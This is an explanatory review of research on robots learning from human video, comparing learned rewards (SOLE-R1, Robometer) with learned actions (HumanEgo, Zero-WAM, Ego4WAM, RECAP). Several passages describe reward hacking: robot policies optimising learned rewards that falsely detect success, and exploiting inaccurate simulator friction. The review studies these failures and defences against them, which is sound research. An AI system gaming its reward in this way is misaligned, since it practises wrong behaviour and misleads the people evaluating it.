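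The failures also differed. When the researchers reviewed 100 attempts, they attributed 42% of GPT-5's errors to detecting a success that hadn't happened, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch opening, or couldn't determine whether the gripper was holding something. Its scores then stayed flat and the robot learned little. This failure is safer because the robot doesn't practise the wrong thing.

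A further test suggests that simulated mistakes, rather than the explanations, protected against reward hacking. Removing the explanations made the scores flatter and noisier, and robots learned less. Reward hacking rose substantially in a different version, which was trained with reversed videos but without the simulated videos in which a program had inserted random mistakes into expert demonstrations. The inserted mistakes therefore gave protection that reversed videos could not, which supports Tian and colleagues' argument. This is also a problem for passive human video, where reversal is often the only source of failures.

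SOLE-R1 takes about one second per frame on an H100, a high-end graphics chip. That was manageable for a real arm that acted once a second in attempts of 20 steps, but it would seriously slow long training runs. Each real task had only one training run. The tasks also included opening and closing drawers, which appear in the robot datasets used for training, so some of the "unseen" tasks were again familiar tasks in a new place.

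### Filming mistakes on purpose

If reward models lack examples of failure, people can act some out. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) filmed a person doing each of five tasks once correctly and 19 times wrongly in the robot's scene. They compared these videos with three other sources of failure: a person guiding the robot's arm through a mistake, the robot's own attempts, and scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene. They fine-tuned a separate version of Robometer on each source, then let a real arm practise three tasks with each version. A person also marked whether each attempt had succeeded.

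With the original Robometer, the arm's success rate after practice averaged 40%. On cup stacking, it fell from 45% before practice to 5% after. Some cups were stacked from the start, and in one recording the model gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved.

Further training on any of the four sources raised the average to between 60% and 73%. Guiding the arm by hand worked best but took the most time, and the human videos were competitive with it. With only five examples per task, Robometer ranked attempts better after training on human mistakes than after training on the robot's own attempts. This is the most direct evidence so far that human video of failures can improve a reward that a robot then optimises.

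However, the person made the mistakes on the same tasks, with the same objects, in front of the same robot. This setup is very different from passive video, and the results don't show that the lessons carry over to a new task. Each result also comes from only 20 test attempts.

Training the reward further on ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved it, but training on 20 made it worse than no further training. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues point out that the larger sets also meant longer training, which may be the real cause. They had to choose the amount of data using 250 recordings that people had labelled, and even those were a poor guide to how well the robot would do after practice. Over 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation between ranking accuracy and success after practice was 0.40, which could be chance.

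People can also film how to recover from a mistake. For *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people set up a failed state, such as a badly placed disk, and record only the correction. One person could record about 517 corrections an hour by hand, compared with 49 by steering a robot.

Ge and colleagues used the recordings to train a policy, not a reward. The network uses the human recordings to learn when a correction is needed and how large it should be, and robot recordings to learn the direction and the grip. With 50 robot recoveries per task, the robot recovered from 52.5% of failed states. Adding 300 human recoveries raised this to 85%. With only the human recoveries, the rate was 8.8%.

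The same videos could be useful for learning a reward. They show a hand backing away for a good reason, which a reward based on distance to a goal image tends to penalise, and annotators have already marked where each correction ends. But the videos start after the mistake, so a network trained on them would see badly placed disks without seeing how they were knocked out of place.

Staged videos also show only the mistakes that somebody thought of. A robot can find others over thousands of practice attempts, so people would have to keep watching it and adding new examples. This would add back some of the labour that a learned reward is supposed to save.

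## Why learn a reward from human video when a robot can learn actions from it?

Researchers can use human video to estimate how the person's hand moved, convert that motion into gripper movements, and train a policy to imitate them. This avoids reward hacking because the robot has no reward to optimise. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, separates methods that treat observed behaviour as a reward or goal from methods that infer actions from it. Methods that infer actions have some impressive recent results.

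### From a hand to a gripper

To recover actions, one network estimates the position of the hand's joints in each frame, and another tracks the camera, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hand. *Ego4WAM* then treats the hand as a two-fingered gripper. With the tips of the thumb and index finger at p_thumb and p_index, the gripper's position and opening are

p = ½(p_thumb + p_index) and g = ‖p_thumb − p_index‖

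If the two fingertips are 6 centimetres apart, the gripper is centred midway between them and opens 6 centimetres wide. Researchers call this conversion retargeting. A policy can learn to predict the resulting gripper positions, and standard geometry converts them into joint angles for a particular arm.

Learning actions from human video is weakest at contact with objects. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that tracking errors can corrupt the action labels, which the robot then learns to copy. Even accurate tracking may not be enough. *DexMachina* (2025) notes that retargeted hand poses look human but often fail to manipulate the object. *Ego2Sim2Humanoid* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier methods for converting the movement without checking that the robot would touch and move the object.

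### Half an hour in smart glasses

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He et al., 2026) trained policies from human video without robot data. For each of four tasks, a person recorded 30 minutes of demonstrations while wearing glasses that track the hands and head. Software erased the arm from the images and drew a virtual gripper in its place. The policy also received the position of every object and hand, and each hand's position relative to each object.

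Those positions mattered far more than how the images looked. In a task where two arms water a flower pot, a policy trained on unedited human images succeeded 7.5% of the time. Training on images of a real robot, which removes the visual difference, raised this only to 32.5%. Training on the unedited human images with the positions added raised it to 85%, and the full system reached 95%.

HumanEgo succeeded in 92.5% of 40 attempts at each of four tasks, averaged over all four. ACT, a standard imitation method, reached 51.2% after training on 30 minutes of teleoperation. The two policies have different designs, so a test that used the same HumanEgo policy with both kinds of data is more informative. In that test, which covered only the task of serving bread, the policy succeeded 95% of the time after training on human video and 65% after training on teleoperation. A human demonstration took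 about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so half an hour yielded roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones. The human recordings were also smoother and more varied.

This is strong evidence that a robot can learn actions from video someone films on purpose, but weaker evidence that it can learn them from passive video. HumanEgo relies on the glasses' stereo hand tracking, and its success drops sharply with single-camera tracking. It also assumes an object stays fixed in the hand once grasped, and has worked only with two-fingered grippers. Each new task needs new recordings and a newly trained policy.

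### A video as the instruction

*Zero-WAM* avoids retraining by taking a video of a person doing the new task as its instruction. It is a world-action model, a network that predicts both what the robot's camera will record next and which actions will produce it. One part uses the human video to predict the next stretch of robot video. A second part predicts the actions from that output and does not receive the human video.

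To learn this, the model needs pairs of human and robot videos showing the same task. Few such pairs exist, so the researchers generated the human half. They used an image editor to turn the first frame of a robot recording into a scene for a person, then used a video generator to animate the hands. This produced 74,200 pairs covering 8,600 tasks. Zero-WAM is therefore evidence that human video can specify a task, but it provides little evidence about how much skill a robot can learn from real human footage.

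The main test used seven simulated tasks that were absent from the robot training data, with 300 attempts at each:

| Policy | Earlier training on robot data | Instruction | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-Action | None | Text | 10.98% |
| Zero-WAM | None | Human video | 36.36% |
| LingBot-VA | Large robot datasets | Text | 17.45% |
| Zero-WAM | Robot data balanced by task | Text | 39.44% |
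| Zero-WAM | Robot data balanced by task | Human video | 46.95% |

Zero-WAM scored 47% and LingBot-VA 17%, but most of that gap comes from the balanced robot data. A version of Zero-WAM that never used human video as an instruction reached 39%. Video instructions added 25 percentage points for a policy without earlier robot training, but fewer than 8 for one with it.

During training, the model could often predict the next frames from the robot's recent ones without using the human video. To make it use the video, the researchers also trained it to predict several stretches further into the future. Without that extra objective, the success rate fell to 28.55%, below that of the text-only version.

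Even the instructions in this test were synthetic. The researchers generated them from successful simulated robot recordings of the seven tasks, but didn't train the policy on those recordings. On real arms, Zero-WAM succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts at placing objects in containers, compared with 13 for LingBot-VA. It succeeded 10 times to LingBot-VA's 3 at moving three objects in order, and 5 times to 0 at inserting table legs. These tests used new objects, orders or positions within kinds of task that the robot had already practised from demonstrations, which is easier than a completely new task.

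### Do more hours help?

*Ego4WAM* gives the most useful evidence on scaling because it tests whether robots complete tasks, instead of how well a model predicts human movements. It also separates the number of hours from the number of tasks. With the same 500 tasks, increasing human video from 1,000 to 4,000 hours raised success on a simulated generalisation test from 5.0% to 7.8%, and on long tasks from 12.0% to 16.2%. Expanding to 6,000 tasks and 12,000 hours gave 7.0% and 16.2% on the same tests, so three times as much video did no better. Success on precise tasks fell as rarer activities were added. The benchmark may just measure common tasks, but total hours are still a poor guide to what a robot will gain.

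The study also tested video without action labels. Before training on robot demonstrations, the model learned from human video either by predicting future frames alone or by predicting frames and actions together. The second method also used about 90 hours of robot data.

| Training on human video | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 3.15% |
| Frames and actions, 12,000 hours | 6.42% |
| Frames only, 15,000 hours | 9.45% |
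| Frames only, then frames and actions | 10.78% |
| Frames only, and the policy sees the predicted frames | 14.35% |

All these rates are low, but the benchmark is hard. The best average in the paper's comparison was 22.48%, from OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. The third row matters most for reward learning. A major attraction of rewards is that they can use footage from which nobody has recovered the hand's movements. Predicting future frames can use that footage too, and here it tripled the policy's success rate.

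This study still needed robot data alongside human video. In a real cloth-folding task, 500 human demonstrations and 100 robot demonstrations gave 80% success in familiar conditions. With the same human demonstrations but only 20 from the robot, success fell below 80%, and training first on thousands of hours of other tasks brought it back. HumanEgo needed no robot demonstrations, perhaps because its glasses track hands well and its policy receives object positions directly.

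### When copying isn't enough

For a task that a gripper can do in roughly the way a hand does, it is hard to do better than imitation. The robot doesn't need thousands of attempts, and nobody has to reset the scene or judge success. The robot may copy mistakes from the recordings or the hand tracking, but it isn't optimizing a reward, so it can't learn new bad behavior from falsely high scores.

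The drawback is that imitation gives the robot no reason to depart from the demonstration when its own body calls for something else. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, tested this with a four-fingered robot hand and one video per task. They tracked the object in the video and rewarded a simulated robot for moving it along the same path:

r = exp(−α · d)

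Here α is a constant, and d is the sum of the distances between a few points fixed to the object and their target positions at that moment. They used only one pose of the hand, the one just before the object started moving, as the robot's starting position.

One task was to tip up a plate lying flat on a table, lift it and put it in a rack. The person raised the plate with the ring and little fingers before grasping it. The robot, whose hand was much larger, learned to tip the plate with its ring finger and hold it between the other two fingers. An extra reward for following the person's hand slowed learning without substantially improving the final result.

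The researchers compared these policies with three ways of copying the hand's movements from the same video. Across seven real tasks, with ten attempts each, practice with the reward beat direct replay by 67 percentage points. It beat a replay adjusted to the object's starting position by 55 points and a policy that imitated 30 such replays by 68 points.

However, a policy can exploit errors in the simulator even when the reward measures the right thing. Some policies failed on the real robot because they had learned to rely on the simulator's inaccurate friction.

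Researchers can also use human video for both rewards and actions. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) rewards the robot for reproducing the object's movement and uses the retargeted hand movement to guide its exploration. The retargeted movement then only has to get the robot close enough to learn from the reward, and that learning can correct errors in the movement.

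### Improving on imitation with RECAP

The best evidence that a learned evaluation can improve a policy after imitation comes from RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a policy that already imitates robot demonstrations. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.

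RECAP trains a value function to predict how many steps remain before success. The reward is −1 per step, 0 at a successful finish and a large penalty for failure. On successful attempts, the value function predicts the same quantity that Alakuijala and colleagues learned to predict from human clips, but it also learns from the robot's failures.

To judge an action, RECAP compares what the value function predicted before it with what happened over the next N steps:

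A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where n = N. This number is the action's advantage. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 100 more steps. Ten steps later, it predicts 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, because the robot saved 20 steps. If it still needs 95, the advantage is −5.

RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage passes a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise. It labels all human corrections positive. The policy trains on all of these actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the policy receives the positive label, which steers it towards the better actions it has learned.

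This practice with RECAP more than doubled the policy's successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved its failures. Human corrections can't explain all of the improvement. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

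The main comparisons don't include a policy that only imitated the robot's successful attempts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required a value function. They also measure improvement over the imitating policy, so they don't show that the robot outperformed the people who demonstrated the tasks.

RECAP is evidence for learned evaluation, but not for learning it from human video. Its value function started from a vision-language model and learned to predict values from tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's success labels. RECAP doesn't test whether a value function learned from human video could do part of this evaluation. V-PTR gives some reason to doubt it, because it kept the image network from its video-trained value function but relearned the values from robot data.

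### Has anyone compared the two uses?

No published study seems to have compared a learned reward with learned actions on the same human videos, robot and tasks while giving both the same chance to practise. Lum and colleagues come closest to matching the videos, robot and tasks, but they wrote the reward formula by hand, and only the policies trained with it could practise in the simulator. The *X-Sim* tests by Dan and colleagues have the same problem, since neither of the methods that copied human hand motion used simulation.

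*Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) includes a more even comparison, though it uses tracked human movements instead of video. One baseline rewarded the robot for movements that a classifier couldn't distinguish from a person's. Another retargeted the human movements to the robot and trained the policy on them as it practised. Both also received a sparse reward for the task, but the human data didn't help either of them enough to learn well. This is weak evidence, since a reward for looking human is different from a reward for making progress.

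In *Learning from Failure*, the successor to V-PTR, human video seemed to help the policy more than the value model. This slightly favours learning actions, but the study didn't test a version in which only the policy came from human video.

A fair test would train four versions of one system: one without human video, one that learns actions from it, one that learns a reward from it, and one that learns both. All four would need the same robot demonstrations, starting network, object and hand tracking, simulator and number of practice attempts. All four should also receive a plain success signal during practice, as well as any learned reward. Otherwise the test would confuse the value of the video with the value of practice. *Ego-CEVR* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this design for policies. It keeps the robot demonstrations fixed, adds ten hours of either human video or robot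 head-camera video, and reports that the human video improved performance.

Which approach works better probably depends on how much the robot practises. Copied actions can be useful on the first attempt, but a reward can't help a new policy that never practises unless there are recordings it can be used to select or reweight. Measuring success before practice, after 50 attempts and after 500 would show whether a robot trained with the reward ever matches one that copies actions, and whether it later starts to exploit the reward.
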